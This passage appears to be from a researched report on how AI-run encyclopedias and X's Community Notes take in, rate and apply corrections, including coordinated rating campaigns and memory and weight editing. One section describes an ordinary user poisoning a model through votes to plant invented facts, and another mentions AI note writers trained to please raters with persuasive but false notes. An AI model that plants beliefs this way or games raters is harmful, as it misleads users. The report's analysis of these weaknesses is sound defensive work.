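| | Grokipedia | Collaborative Notes |
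|---|---|---|
| Who writes the text | Grok | Grok |
| Who suggests changes | Readers and Grok | Community Notes contributors |
| Who rules on the suggestions | Grok | Grok |
| Who decides whether the public sees the result | Grok | Human raters |
| What the public sees if nobody acts | The existing article | No note |

The last row matters most when the system makes a mistake or stops working. On Grokipedia, a false sentence stays public until Grok removes it, so the April halt left every known error in place. In Collaborative Notes, a draft that nobody rates stays hidden, which protects readers from bad drafts but also keeps accurate notes from people who have seen a misleading post. An encyclopedia could combine the two approaches by letting the AI make well-sourced corrections to dates immediately and holding riskier changes, such as accusations against living people, until human reviewers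 approve them.

Raters can block a note, but they can't make Grok include a fact it rejects. They can write a competing note instead, whereas a Grokipedia reader whose correction Grok rejects has no other way to change the article. If an AI system makes the final decision on the wording, giving people an alternative like this is a useful check on its mistakes.

Even with human raters, a false note can be rated helpful because people on both sides share the false belief, and an accurate note can fail because too few people saw it. De and colleagues measured how raters received the notes, not how many were accurate. Their data are public, so independent checkers could take a random sample of revisions and compare the claims before and after with reliable sources. They would also need to check suggestions the AI rejected, or they would miss every true correction it turned away.

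## Counting many users' support and resisting organised campaigns

Suppose an encyclopedia receives 400 messages about its article on the bridge, all saying the bridge opened in 1932. They could come from 400 people who have each seen a different document, 400 people who have read the same plaque, or one person with 400 accounts. Wikipedia's editors try to avoid this problem by weighing arguments instead of counting votes. Community Notes counts votes but gives more weight to agreement between people who usually disagree. X publishes the vote-counting code and the ratings, so outsiders can study how the system fails.

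### Why a majority vote fails

Community Notes originally published a note if at least 84% of its raters called it helpful. As Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri (2026) explain in *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*, contributors tended to approve notes from their own political side and reject notes from the other. The side with more raters could therefore get a poor note published or block a good one. On February 28, 2022, Community Notes switched to bridging, which counts support for a note only to the extent that it comes from people who usually disagree with each other.

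Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from before and after the switch. Contributors became less clearly divided into two opposing camps, although the share of negative interactions between them rose from 32% to 39%. Ten independent evaluators also scored 160 of the notes. The average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8, but with such a small sample the difference could be due to chance. The study gives some evidence that bridging weakened partisan voting, but only weak evidence that it produced better notes. The platform was also changing in other ways at the same time.

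### The rating model

The program counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and it predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

- The overall mean measures how favourable ratings are across the whole programme.
- The rater's leniency is how much more favourable this person's ratings are than average. Approval from someone who likes almost every note adds little.
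- The rater's viewpoint is a positive or negative number that the program infers from the person's past ratings. The note has a viewpoint too. If the two have the same sign, their product is positive and the program expects approval. If the signs differ, it expects disapproval.
- The note's helpfulness is the support that the other terms can't explain, and it serves as the note's score.

The program estimates all these numbers together, choosing the values that bring the predicted ratings closest to the real ones. It uses no labels for who is on the left or the right. In *Gaming Consensus*, Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026) explain that a single viewpoint number works in practice because it captures the main line of disagreement, which is usually political. X publishes a note if its helpfulness reaches 0.40, its viewpoint lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and it passes several other checks.

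Suppose the overall mean is 0.2, all raters have average leniency, and their viewpoints are either +0.5 or −0.5. A note receives 100 ratings. All 90 raters on the positive side call it helpful, and all 10 on the negative side call it unhelpful. After subtracting the mean, the positive side's ratings leave 0.8 and the negative side's leave −0.2. The note's helpfulness *h* and viewpoint *v* must then satisfy:

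*h* + 0.5*v* = 0.8

*h* − 0.5*v* = −0.2

The solution gives the note a helpfulness of *h* = 0.3 and a viewpoint of *v* = 1. Its 90% support is enough under the old majority rule, but its helpfulness is below 0.40 and its viewpoint is far too strong. Adding another thousand raters from the positive side would not change *h* or *v*.

Suppose that 80% of each side calls a second note helpful and the rest call it unhelpful. Each side's average rating is 0.6, so *h* is 0.6 and *v* is 0. The majority rule would reject this note because its 80% support is below 84%, but bridging favours it.

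### Why most notes never appear

The example leaves out a penalty that pulls the scores of notes with few ratings toward zero. Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, works out its effect. Let *k* be the number of ratings, and let *r* be the average amount left over after subtracting the overall mean, each rater's leniency and the viewpoint term. Then:

score = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

The penalty has the same effect as adding about nine imaginary ratings with *r* = 0. If the real ratings have *r* = 0.6, ten of them give a score of 0.6 × 10 / 18.97 = 0.32, which is too low, but twenty give a high enough score of 0.6 × 20 / 28.97 = 0.41.

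| Ratings | Score if *r* is 0.6 | *r* needed to reach 0.40 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.21 | 1.12 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.76 |
| 20 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| 50 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.55 | 0.44 |

The penalty stops a handful of friends from publishing a note, but it also hides good notes that few people happen to see. Laprevotte examined 529,847 undecided notes that had passed the other main checks, and found that about a third had an *r* of at least 0.40 and lacked only enough ratings. Many will never get them, since 44.3% of the older notes in that group received no further ratings from qualified raters after the first day.

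Supportive ratings can also lower a note's score, because a new rating raises the score only if it leaves more than the current score. If the note with twenty ratings and a score of 0.41 gets three more ratings that are mildly supportive and each leave 0.2, its score falls to 12.6 / 31.97 = 0.39, and X stops showing it.

Selvam and colleagues used data on 1.85 million notes, running to January 2025. Of these notes, 7.9% had helpful status, 4.0% had unhelpful status, and 88.1% still needed more ratings. Notes that appeared took an average of 26 hours to do so, according to figures cited in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (Truong, Wu and colleagues, 2025). A post on X gets half of its reposts in roughly the first six hours. The same paper reports that Meta, which adopted a version of X's program, publishes only about 6% of its notes.

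Low publication rates don't mean that raters dislike most notes. *AI Writers on Community Notes*, an analysis by the policy institute R Street of data from September 2025 to March 2026, found that among notes that had received a verdict, 68.5% of the human-written ones and 88.8% of the AI-written ones were rated helpful. The undecided notes include many with too few ratings and others whose support came almost entirely from one side.

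An AI system that required this much agreement before correcting a small bridge's opening date would probably never correct it. It can treat broad support as evidence, but it shouldn't require it when a good document already proves the error.

### Burying an accurate note

Truong and colleagues tested how well the program withstands dishonest raters. Nobody knows which real notes deserve to appear, so they simulated 20,000 notes and 10,750 raters and gave every note a true helpfulness. They distributed about 1.84 million simulated ratings unevenly, because some notes on X attract far more raters than others. They then ran X's published program and compared its decisions with the true values.

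In a small test where everybody rated every note, the program left only 1.3% of the helpful notes unpublished. With realistically sparse ratings, it left about 30–40% of them unpublished, even though all the raters were honest and neither they nor the notes were politically polarised. When the notes were highly polarised, almost 80% of the published ones were unhelpful.

Next, the researchers added raters who behaved honestly except that they marked down notes they recognised as helpful. When these raters acted independently, the program published none of the truly helpful notes once they made up about 12% of all raters. When they coordinated against notes with one viewpoint, about 20% of raters were enough to suppress all the notes they targeted. Notes with the opposite viewpoint were almost unaffected, so readers would still see plenty of good notes and might not notice that those with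 the targeted viewpoint were missing. Under less favourable conditions, such as a polarised population, as few as 5% of raters could suppress 90% of the notes they targeted.

To filter out dishonest raters, the program removes people whose ratings match the final verdict less than two-thirds of the time. This worked while dishonest raters were rare, but above about 12%, they shifted the verdicts enough that their own ratings appeared accurate.

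An AI system that scored its users by how often it had accepted their corrections would have the same weakness. A group that got enough false corrections accepted would earn a good record, and the people who objected would earn a bad one. The developer should base such scores on a sample of claims that somebody has checked against documents.

A real campaign can concentrate on one note, whereas the simulation spread its dishonest raters across all of them. A campaign may therefore need far fewer people than the simulation's 20%, which would be over 200,000 on a platform with more than a million raters. CJR's *Get Noted* (2025) describes a Telegram channel with more than 160,000 subscribers whose owner had posted a false claim about Jacqueline Kennedy on X. After a note refuting the claim achieved helpful status, the owner asked subscribers to rate it unhelpful. The note lost its status about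 a day later, but notes can also lose their status through ordinary ratings, so the timing doesn't prove that the appeal worked. CJR found at least twenty other such appeals on that channel and one other.

Laprevotte's simulations suggest that such a campaign could have worked with very few people. In a reconstruction of X's core program, a single hostile rating from an established account was enough to unpublish 24.4% of a sample of published notes, and five were enough for 66.4%. Many notes pass the publication threshold only narrowly. X's full system has further defences that the reconstruction leaves out, so the real figures are probably lower.

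### Making a poor note look popular

Bridging can also overestimate the breadth of a note's support. The program infers raters' viewpoints only from their past ratings, so people who plan together can make their accounts look more diverse than they are. When those accounts all support one note, the program may count this as agreement between people with opposing views.

Selvam and colleagues used historical data to calculate how many coordinated ratings each note less than two weeks old would need to reach 0.40. Among notes that scored below the median, up to 10.7% needed fewer than ten. That figure assumes that the coordinated accounts span the full range of viewpoints. With the narrower range that the researchers had achieved in a simulation, it was 7.0%. None of the notes that the program had already scored low enough to call unhelpful could reach 0.40 with fewer than ten ratings.

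They also proved that a "not helpful" rating can sometimes raise a note's score, which they call arguably undesirable. Because mild approval can also lower a score, as Laprevotte found, a rater can't be sure which way a vote will count.

Four of the paper's seven authors work on Community Notes at xAI, and Selvam was an intern there. Their jobs give them a reason to present the system's defences favourably, but also let them deploy a new defence before publishing the weakness. The paper's figures cover only the core formula. On the live site, a poor note that reaches the public also attracts new raters, who may vote it back down.

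### What the defences cost

X has added several checks to the core formula. Selvam and colleagues describe most of them, and each has a price:

| Defence | What X does | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting accounts that act together | Drops their ratings, or recalculates the score without them | Honest people with similar interests may look coordinated |
| Discounting the busiest raters | Recalculates the score without the most active 0.1%, and asks for more ratings if it falls too low | Notes that depend on dedicated volunteers take longer |
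| Requiring support from both sides | Publishes a note only if it has at least four helpful ratings from each side | Notes that interest only one side stay hidden |
| Consulting a sample of raters | Recalculates the score from ratings that X itself asked for, and blocks the note if the two scores differ too much | Enough of the people asked must reply |
| Waiting | Holds a newly successful note for about 30 to 60 minutes while more ratings arrive | The misleading post keeps spreading |

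A coordinated group is easier to detect the more often it acts, because the same accounts keep appearing together, so a group that acts only once is harder to detect.

The sample is the new defence from the research. A campaign depends on its members choosing which note to rate, but they can't choose whom X will ask. Selvam and colleagues estimate that manipulating one vulnerable note might cost about $30 if only the core formula protected it, nearly all of it for maintaining accounts with verified phone numbers. If only a random 1% of accounts could affect each note, the group would need 100 times as many accounts. An AI encyclopedia could likewise ask randomly chosen readers whether a disputed passage matches its source, and give little weight to anyone it didn't ask.

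X also restricts who can take part. According to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes* (2026), X accepts only people who have used the site for at least six months, verified a phone number and followed its rules. New contributors can rate notes but must earn the right to write them. Twitter's *Birdwatch getting new onboarding process, more visible notes* explains how this requirement began in 2022. People gain points when their ratings match a note's eventual status, can write notes once they have five points, and can temporarily lose that right if their notes keep failing. BGR's *Twitter's Community Notes Feature Is Getting More Restrictive* quotes the programme's announcement that the requirement had improved the average note so much that it would now apply to existing contributors too.

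Someone could earn points dishonestly by waiting for the verdict and then agreeing with it. *Contributor Scores*, a copy of X's documentation from 2024, describes how X prevents this. A rating normally counts toward a person's record only if they made it before the note's first verdict and within 48 hours of the note's creation, because X releases the ratings after that. An AI system that keeps records on its users should likewise give credit only for corrections it received before anyone published the answer.

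Earned rights have subtler drawbacks. Bertani and colleagues suggest that people may rate notes unhelpful because it is an easy way to gain points. Spotting one flaw takes less work than checking that every source supports a note. Awarding points for matching the verdict also puts experts at a disadvantage when they are right and most people are wrong. For corrections to facts, a user's record should affect how much effort the system spends on a vague complaint, but it should never stop the system from considering a newcomer's evidence, such as a scanned newspaper.

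### Quotas for AI writers

AI programs can write notes much faster than people can rate them. Indicator's *Community fact-checking on X survived Elon Musk. It may not survive AI* warned in 2025 that this would lengthen the queue, since AI accounts can write notes but not rate them. X responded with an entrance test followed by a quota. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), who run the programme at X, describe the rules in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*.

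A new AI writer submits practice notes, and X examines the latest 50. At least 95% of them must have working links, and at least 98% must pass an automatic classifier for harassment and abuse. A second classifier scores each note on whether it addresses the post's claims without adding opinion. At least 30% of the notes must score above the bottom fifth of published notes, and no more than 30% may score within the range of the bottom twentieth or lower. None of these tests directly checks whether a note is true. A working link may lead to a page that doesn't support the claim, as happened with Grokipedia's footnotes about Savage.

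After the test, the number of notes a writer may submit each day depends mainly on its hit rate:

hit rate = (helpful notes − unhelpful notes) / all notes

X calculates this over recent notes. Over a two-week period, it leaves out undecided notes with fewer than ten ratings, so that writers aren't penalised for choosing posts that few people saw.

| Hit rate | Notes allowed per day |
|---|---|
| 5% | 15 |
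| 10% | 50 |
| 15% | 200 |
| 20% or more | 500 |

The quota rises faster than the hit rate, so a writer that doubles its hit rate from 10% to 20% can submit ten times as many notes. A writer also can't submit far more than its recent average. If at least three of its last five decided notes were unhelpful, its limit drops to five notes a day, and if eight of its last ten were, it drops to two.

These rules are much stricter than those for human writers. Among human-written notes that reached a verdict or at least ten ratings, 10.4% were helpful and 9.0% were unhelpful, a hit rate (helpful minus unhelpful) of 1.4%. An AI writer with that record could submit about five notes a day.

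Miller and colleagues counted 65 accounts that had begun the entrance process, of which 32 had gone on to publish notes for rating and 19 of those were still active. The largest writer is X's own Community Writer, which follows the same rules as outsiders. In June 2026 it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of those that were rated helpful, but received only 22% of the ratings. It does this partly by deleting its own notes when early ratings suggest they will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but a campaign could exploit it by giving a note bad ratings in its first few minutes.

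A similar quota would suit an AI encyclopedia such as Grokipedia, which receives thousands of suggestions from a few people. Users could send hundreds of corrections if their earlier ones usually held up, but only a few each day if they usually failed. The quota should limit how many of a person's claims the system checks, but not change how it judges the evidence for them, because someone who has been wrong twenty times may still be right the next time.

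### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes a different way to reduce the backlog. Instead of requiring a fixed score, X could publish a note once the ratings behind it are stronger than those behind notes it has already published. The rule compares notes on eight measures, four for each side of the viewpoint scale: the weight of support, the weight of opposition, the number of raters, and the number of raters with strong views. X would publish a note if it met four conditions:

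1. It is at least as strong on all eight measures as five notes that X has already published.
2. No note that X has rejected is at least as strong as this one on all eight.
3. Its total support is at least equal to roughly eight typical ratings.
4. It would still pass if one more rater on either side opposed it as strongly as the rule allows.

Under this rule, a supportive rating can never count against a note, because it only adds to the measures of support. The rule also lets X explain a decision by naming five published notes that had weaker support, which is easier to understand than a score of 0.41.

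Laprevotte replayed the rule on 857,256 notes from November 2025 to August 2026. X had published 91,670 of them. The new rule would have published 105,019, including 75.4% of those X published and 35,945 that X did not. It would have published the notes in both groups a median of 0.9 hours earlier than X did. Laprevotte judged the notes' quality by ratings that the rule had not used, from people to whom X had shown notes at random. These raters called the added notes helpful 85.8% of the time, compared with 86.5% for notes that only X had published and 90.8% for all of X's published notes.

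The added notes are therefore about as good as the weaker notes X chose, but worse than X's average choice. Of the added notes that the rule admitted before X would have locked their status, 34.1% no longer met the rule's standard by the time of the lock. Rechecking notes until the lock would leave 22,351 additions, which the random raters approved 91.0% of the time.

The rule would also make it harder for manipulators to suppress notes but easier for them to get notes published. Used alongside X's core program, it would cut the share of published notes that one established account could suppress from 24.4% to 5.6%, but raise the share of pending notes that five such accounts could get published from 4.0% to 17.7%. Laprevotte tested a stricter version, in which a note must still qualify after losing one supportive rating. That lowered the 17.7% to 11.9%, but lost almost half the additional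 notes and most of the gain in speed. A platform more worried about censorship than about planted falsehoods might accept more of the second to reduce the first, but an encyclopedia that treats a wrong change as four times as harmful as a wrong refusal probably shouldn't.

Precedents could also make an AI judge more consistent. Before rejecting a correction, the system could look for similar ones it had accepted on weaker evidence, which might have prevented Grok's opposite rulings on the same passage. Laprevotte's method compares precedents only by how people rated the notes, regardless of subject. To rule on factual corrections, the system would have to compare the sources. It should also exclude precedents it has since overturned, so that one bad ruling doesn't lead to many more.

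### When votes train the model

A false note affects one post, but a successful campaign to influence a model trained on users' votes can change the answers everyone gets. Many developers have considered this risk small because one person's votes are a tiny part of the total and because they expected such training to change a model's style more than its knowledge. *LLM Hypnosis* tests both assumptions. Its attacker is an ordinary user who can only write prompts and vote on the model's replies, whereas attackers in earlier studies of poisoned votes could usually write the replies too.

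The main experiment trained Zephyr-7B, a small open model, on 2,000 rated replies, 200 of which came from the attacker. The attacker wanted the model to treat an invented African animal called a wag as real. The model chose the false statement about wags in 5% of multiple-choice questions before training and 65% afterwards. With false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%. The model's results on a general knowledge test barely changed, so a developer who looked only at such tests would have seen nothing wrong.

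Adding honest votes did little to weaken the attack. With 100 hostile examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial claim 73% of the time. The attack's success depended mostly on the number of hostile examples, not their share, perhaps because votes on unrelated subjects don't correct what the model learned about this one. A company can't assume that votes from millions of users will outweigh a few hundred targeted ones.

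The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In the ordinary experiments, it never repeated the false facts in such answers. It did so 16% of the time when 5,000 of the 10,000 training examples were hostile. The attack was also far less effective with direct preference optimisation, the training method that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues used. With that method, the model picked the false choice in about 11% of multiple-choice questions. The experiments used models with about 7 billion weights, and commercial developers may have safeguards that outsiders can't test. So the paper shows that votes can plant false facts, but it is poor evidence that one person could rewrite what a leading chatbot says about the world.

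A filter that tries to exclude hostile voters by removing people who disagree with the majority would fail on an obscure subject, because the attackers may be the only people who vote on it. It would be safer for the developer to limit how many votes from one account can enter the training data, and to look for clusters of votes about the same rare claim. Best of all, the developer could keep votes on factual claims out of the reward until somebody has checked the claims. Before releasing the new model, the developer should also ask it open questions about the subjects that attracted unusual numbers of votes.

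### Agreement and truth

Even with honest raters and no campaigns, bridging measures whether people with different politics find a note helpful, and they may all be wrong. If a plaque on the bridge gives the wrong opening year, conservatives and progressives will have read the same plaque, and their political differences don't make them independent sources for the date. Agreement across the divide is informative for a political claim because each side had a motive to object, but it adds much less for a date that nobody has a motive to dispute.

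The direct evidence on accuracy is encouraging but narrow. Miller and colleagues cite a study of notes on COVID-19 vaccines that found 97% entirely accurate, and Laprevotte, citing the same study, gives 98%. *Community Notes* (2025), a paper on how the programme depends on professional fact-checkers, likewise says that helpful notes tend to be accurate "at least in some domains", but adds that bridging can't correct biases of omission. Vaccines are unusually well documented, so raters could easily look up the answer, and we shouldn't expect the same accuracy on obscure subjects.

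Accuracy may also fall as AI writers learn what raters like. In *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, Li, De and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on Community Notes at X, proposed training models on the ratings. They warned that this could produce notes that are persuasive and look well sourced but are false. By June 2026, one of the two models behind the Community Writer had been trained on what people had found helpful. Its high success rate could reflect greater accuracy or greater skill at pleasing raters, and only checking the notes' claims could show which. Li and colleagues suggest helping raters by having one AI attack a note and another defend it, so that people judge the sources and not just the prose.

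An AI judge can treat ratings as evidence in the odds rule. Suppose an audit finds that 30% of true corrections win support from both sides and only 5% of false ones do. Such support then has a likelihood ratio of 6. If the initial chance of an error is 5%, support raises the probability that 1931 is wrong to 24%, which is a good reason to search but not to change the date. A lack of support has a ratio of 70 / 95, or about 0.74, and lowers the probability only to 3.7%. It is very weak evidence against a correction because most corrections never attract enough raters.

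The ratio of 6 applies only if the raters had evidence other than the archive page the user had already sent. The system can learn more from the raters' reasons than from their number. If twenty people complain that a source doesn't support a sentence, the system knows exactly what to reread and can confirm the problem without trusting any of them.

The 400 messages about the bridge should therefore prompt one careful search. If they all cite the plaque, the system has one source to check. If one includes a photograph of the opening-day newspaper, that photograph matters more than the other 399 messages. If the evidence still supports 1931, the system should keep the date, explain why to everyone who wrote in, and mention the plaque in the article, since so many readers have evidently seen it.

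## Applying, recording and undoing a decision

Suppose the system accepts that the bridge opened in 1932 after checking the archive page and the independent newspaper report. The corrected year can go into the current conversation, the user's stored memory, a text or list that everyone shares, or the model's weights.

| Where the correction goes | How to apply it | Whom it affects | How to undo it | What tends to fail |
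|---|---|---|---|---|
| This conversation | Reply with the new year | One user, until the conversation ends | Correct it in a later reply | The old year stays in the input and can come back |
| The user's memory | Save a note that the model reads in later conversations | One user | Delete the note and the chats or files behind it | Old notes survive beside the new one |
| A shared text or list of corrections | Edit the text, or add an entry for the model to look up before it answers | Every reader or user | Restore the old version or delete the entry | Other pages and copies keep the old year |
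| The weights | Train or edit the model | Everyone who uses the model | Go back to a saved copy of the old weights | Related facts stay the same, or unrelated ones change |

### Conversations and stored memories

After the system accepts a correction in a conversation, its old answer, "1931", stays in the model's input. Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, measured how much harm an old fact can do when it remains in the input. They gave two models numbered statements and told them that later statements replaced earlier ones. For instance, one statement named Pierre Beaumarchais as the author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and a later one named Thomas Kyd, so Kyd was the right answer.

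The models answered all 74 questions correctly when given the newest statement and three unrelated ones. Replacing one unrelated statement with the outdated one reduced accuracy to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for the larger Qwen3-14B. Every error repeated the outdated fact.

The old facts were often true in the real world, so the models' training probably favoured them. This makes the test harder than simply following the latest statement, but it resembles a user correction, where the original answer, "1931", also came from training. Both models are small, and stronger ones may do better. Poikarayil and colleagues recommend retiring outdated facts or marking them as inactive. In a long conversation, a developer could do this by adding a short list of current facts to the input and labelling the old answer as withdrawn.

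Stored memory has the same problem, but over months instead of minutes. OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* explains that users can correct or delete what ChatGPT remembers about them. But the same detail may be stored in a saved memory, an old chat, a file and a connected email account. Deleting the chat doesn't necessarily delete the memory ChatGPT made from it. The option "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring up the detail less often, but doesn't delete the source.

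Sometimes new information makes an old memory wrong without contradicting it. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who cycles to work and later mentions a broken leg. An assistant planning the next week's commute should not suggest the bicycle. On 400 such scenarios, the best model answered only 55.2% of the test questions correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to act on it. If a user has asked for help with the bridge's centenary party in 2031, a system that accepts the correction to 1932 should likewise ask whether the party is a year early.

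Personal memory is a poor place to store facts about the world, because two users could then get different opening years for the same place. If the system has only the user's word, it can remember that this user believes the opening year was 1932. If it has good evidence for the correction, it should give the corrected year to other users too.

### Shared texts and their copies

A list of corrections reaches every user without changing the weights, and the developer can remove a bad entry in seconds. The model still has to find the entry and follow it, and the experiment with outdated facts shows that it may not. Editing an encyclopedia article is more reliable for its readers, but other AI systems may already have copied the old version.

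Liu (2026), in *When Generated Information Returns*, simulated the reuse of AI-written articles as material for more articles. Four models wrote short articles about 12 facts from a mixture of true and false accounts. In one version, the models also read the previous round's articles, and in the other they read more of the original material instead. By the last round, 92 of 96 articles contained the complete false claim when the models reused earlier articles, compared with 85 of 96 when they didn't. But fewer articles endorsed the claim with reuse (14) than without it (22).

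The reused articles were now worded more cautiously, but they still passed on the error. One included the statement that "most community posts place the event in Houston", which was the wrong city. The next writer could take Houston from that sentence even though nobody had vouched for it.

The models behind this average differed widely, with six of the seven additional articles coming from Kimi-K2.6. False accounts outnumbered true ones three to one in the incoming material, so the errors were unlikely to disappear. Liu then removed the false detail from earlier articles where possible, but the next articles left the false claim uncorrected about as often as they did without the removal (36 of 48, against 35 of 48), probably because the other material still contained it.

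For the bridge, this suggests that fixing one article won't do much while several other pages still give 1931. The system should find the pages it controls and change them together. If an article has to mention 1931, the system should label the year as wrong. If it only wrote "Some sources give 1931", the next AI to read the page could pick up the old date without learning that it had been disproved.

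### Changing the weights

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, compared three ways of making a model accept a new fact. They used invented facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, and mainly tested Llama 3.3 70B:

- **Prompting** put a persuasive description of the fact in the model's instructions. The model used the fact in related tasks but often gave it up when challenged.
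- **Mechanistic editing** changed the weights that seemed to connect a subject with a particular fact. The model might then repeat one part of the new fact without using it consistently.
- **Synthetic document finetuning** trained the model on 40,000 AI-written documents that treated the fact as true, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. The model usually applied the fact in new situations and defended it through a four-turn debate. This worked less well for facts that contradicted basic science.

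The third method is the most thorough, so it is also the most dangerous if the ruling was wrong. Slocum and colleagues found that the trained models often argued back when another model pointed out contradictions. A developer who trained in a false opening date could get a system that argues with the next user who gives the right one. Restoring the old weights would remove the false date, but if the developer had trained in a thousand corrections together, it would remove the other 999 as well.

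Editing one fact should also change the facts that follow from it. If the bridge opened in 1932, its fiftieth anniversary was in 1982, and it was not yet open in November 1931. According to *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* found that models with edited weights got fewer than half of these related facts right. Putting the new fact in the prompt worked better.

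Newer methods have not solved the problem. *SUIT* (2025) reports a test of 100 single edits to well-known subjects. Accuracy on facts that followed logically from an edit was 21% for the AlphaEdit method, 19% for MEMIT and 26% for the paper's own method. Accuracy on facts that an edit should have left unchanged was 100% for AlphaEdit and the paper's own method, but 7% for MEMIT.

Editing a model's weights can also disturb facts far from the intended subject. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) describes such cases and offers a way to predict which facts to retest, based on how a model represents 11,427 facts internally. For a single date, a list of corrections takes fewer resources and is much easier to check. Changing the weights makes more sense at the next scheduled training run, and only for rulings that have already survived some scrutiny.

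### Correcting claims about a person

Two complaints against OpenAI by noyb, a privacy organisation in Vienna, show how hard it is to remove a false claim that a model has generated about someone. The April 2024 complaint concerned a public figure whose birthday ChatGPT had repeatedly got wrong. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), OpenAI refused to correct or erase the date, saying this was impossible. It could block answers to prompts containing the person's name, but that would also block all other information about them.

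The complaint of March 2025 was much more serious. A Norwegian man asked ChatGPT who he was, and it answered that he had murdered two of his sons and was serving 21 years in prison. He had never been accused of a crime. The story correctly gave his home town and the number of his sons, so anyone who knew him could have recognised him. According to noyb's *Complaint* (2025), he complained to OpenAI and got a template reply. noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the output and fine-tune the model.

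ChatGPT later began searching the web when users asked about people, and it stopped telling the story. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) objects that the false information may still be inside the model, and argues that data protection law applies to what a company stores as well as to what it shows. Searching still helps the man because people now get a better answer, but the story could return, for example in a product that uses the same model without a search engine.

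Neither complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian authority tried to arrange a settlement of the birthday case, and by January 2025 the case had reached a complaint-handling unit at Ireland's Data Protection Commission, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The case list in noyb's *Artificial Intelligence* still showed it as pending in October 2026. The Norwegian case moved to the same regulator, and noyb still listed it as pending in late November 2026. The regulator may first have to decide whether every invented statement about an identifiable person counts as personal data, a question Jansen raises in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals*.

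The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Record of Amicable Resolution* (2025) describes a resolved case in which a person in the Netherlands had asked for all the data about them that OpenAI used in training. OpenAI said that its training data had no index by person, and that it could search for a specific detail, such as an email address, but could not find every passage about somebody. It offered to filter the person's verified details out of future training runs.

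That offer would not have helped the Norwegian man much. If the model invented the story, there was no document to filter. A better remedy would be to add the correction to a list that the system checks whenever his name comes up, and to check the finished answer as well. This would block the false story without hiding true information, though somebody would have to keep the list private.

### What the record should hold

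The system should keep a record of each ruling that lets a stranger repeat the work. This is what one might contain for the bridge, with invented details:

| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | "The bridge opened in 1931", in the bridge's article; no source given |
| Correction | Change 1931 to 1932; received May 4, with a link to a county archive page |
| Evidence as it stood | Saved copies of the archive page and a newspaper report, both giving 1932 |
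| Checks | Both sources concern this bridge and not the older one; the newspaper did not rely on the archive; a travel site copied the archive, so it did not count |
| Ruling and reasons | Accept. Two independent sources give 1932, and a search found none for 1931. Probability that 1931 is wrong: 97% |
| Where applied | The bridge's article, the town's article, the list of bridges, the sentence about the anniversary |
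| Decided by | Model version 5.2, instructions of April 20, in a new conversation without the original answer |
| Reopen if | The archive withdraws its page, or a source from the time gives 1931. Another message citing the same page is not enough |

Saved copies matter because web pages change. If the archive corrects its page in June, a link alone would make the May ruling look like a mistake. Recording the model version lets the developer find every ruling made by a version that later proves faulty. Recording where the system applied the change lets it be undone everywhere, including in places that are easy to overlook, such as the sentence about the anniversary.

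### When evidence is withdrawn

If the archive announces that its page was wrong, the system should not automatically return to 1931, because it still has the newspaper report. With the earlier figures, that report alone puts the odds that 1931 is wrong at 10 to 19, a probability of 34%, which is just enough to mark the date as disputed.

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can make this kind of adjustment. In their simplest task, the rule was to choose the candidate with priority or, if nobody had priority, the one with the highest score. The models chose candidate B, who had priority. The researchers then withdrew the priority and asked again. In half the cases, B also had the highest score, so the answer should have stayed the same. In the other half, the models should have switched to the candidate with the highest score.

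All ten open-weight models answered perfectly before the withdrawal. Afterward, their accuracy averaged 93.1% when the answer should change but only 46.7% when it should stay the same. They seemed to drop a conclusion because they had lost one reason for it. Letting them write a short explanation before answering raised accuracy to 74.5% when the answer should stay the same. On FOLIO, a set of logic questions, accuracy in such cases fell from 63.1% before the withdrawal to 30.9% after it.

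The experiment did not test whether a model that had changed its answer from 1931 to 1932 would change it back when the reason for the change no longer held. The closest cases were those that required a change, which the models handled well on the simple task but much worse on ProofWriter, another logic test, where they scored 42.3%. The models had between 4 and 32 billion weights, so a leading commercial system might do better.

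Telling the models to consider the remaining evidence helped by only 3.2 points on average in cases where the answer should stay the same. Training on the same kind of task helped by 31.5 to 53.2 points, depending on the dataset. But training on the candidate task raised accuracy on the other three tasks by only 2 to 6 points, so the models may have learned that task rather than a general skill.

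A good record avoids much of this difficulty, because the system can start a new conversation, supply the saved evidence without the withdrawn archive page, and rule again. The page is then not in the model's input, so the model doesn't have to ignore it.

### A log that changed afterwards

Grokipedia's public log of rulings became inaccurate. DiResta and Robertson found signs that xAI rewrote the encyclopedia on March 14, 2026. When the rewrite changed passages that readers had highlighted, the logging system could no longer find them and relabelled accepted suggestions as "rejected", with the message "Highlighted section not found".

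Ten changes suggested to the article on the actress Prunella Scales in Grokipedia's first week were all approved. The log now labels nine of them as rejected, although the article seems to include the changes. A contributor checking the log would conclude that Grok had rejected a good correction, and a researcher counting the labels would get the wrong acceptance rate. DiResta and Robertson could detect the problem only because the Tow Center had saved an earlier copy of the log.

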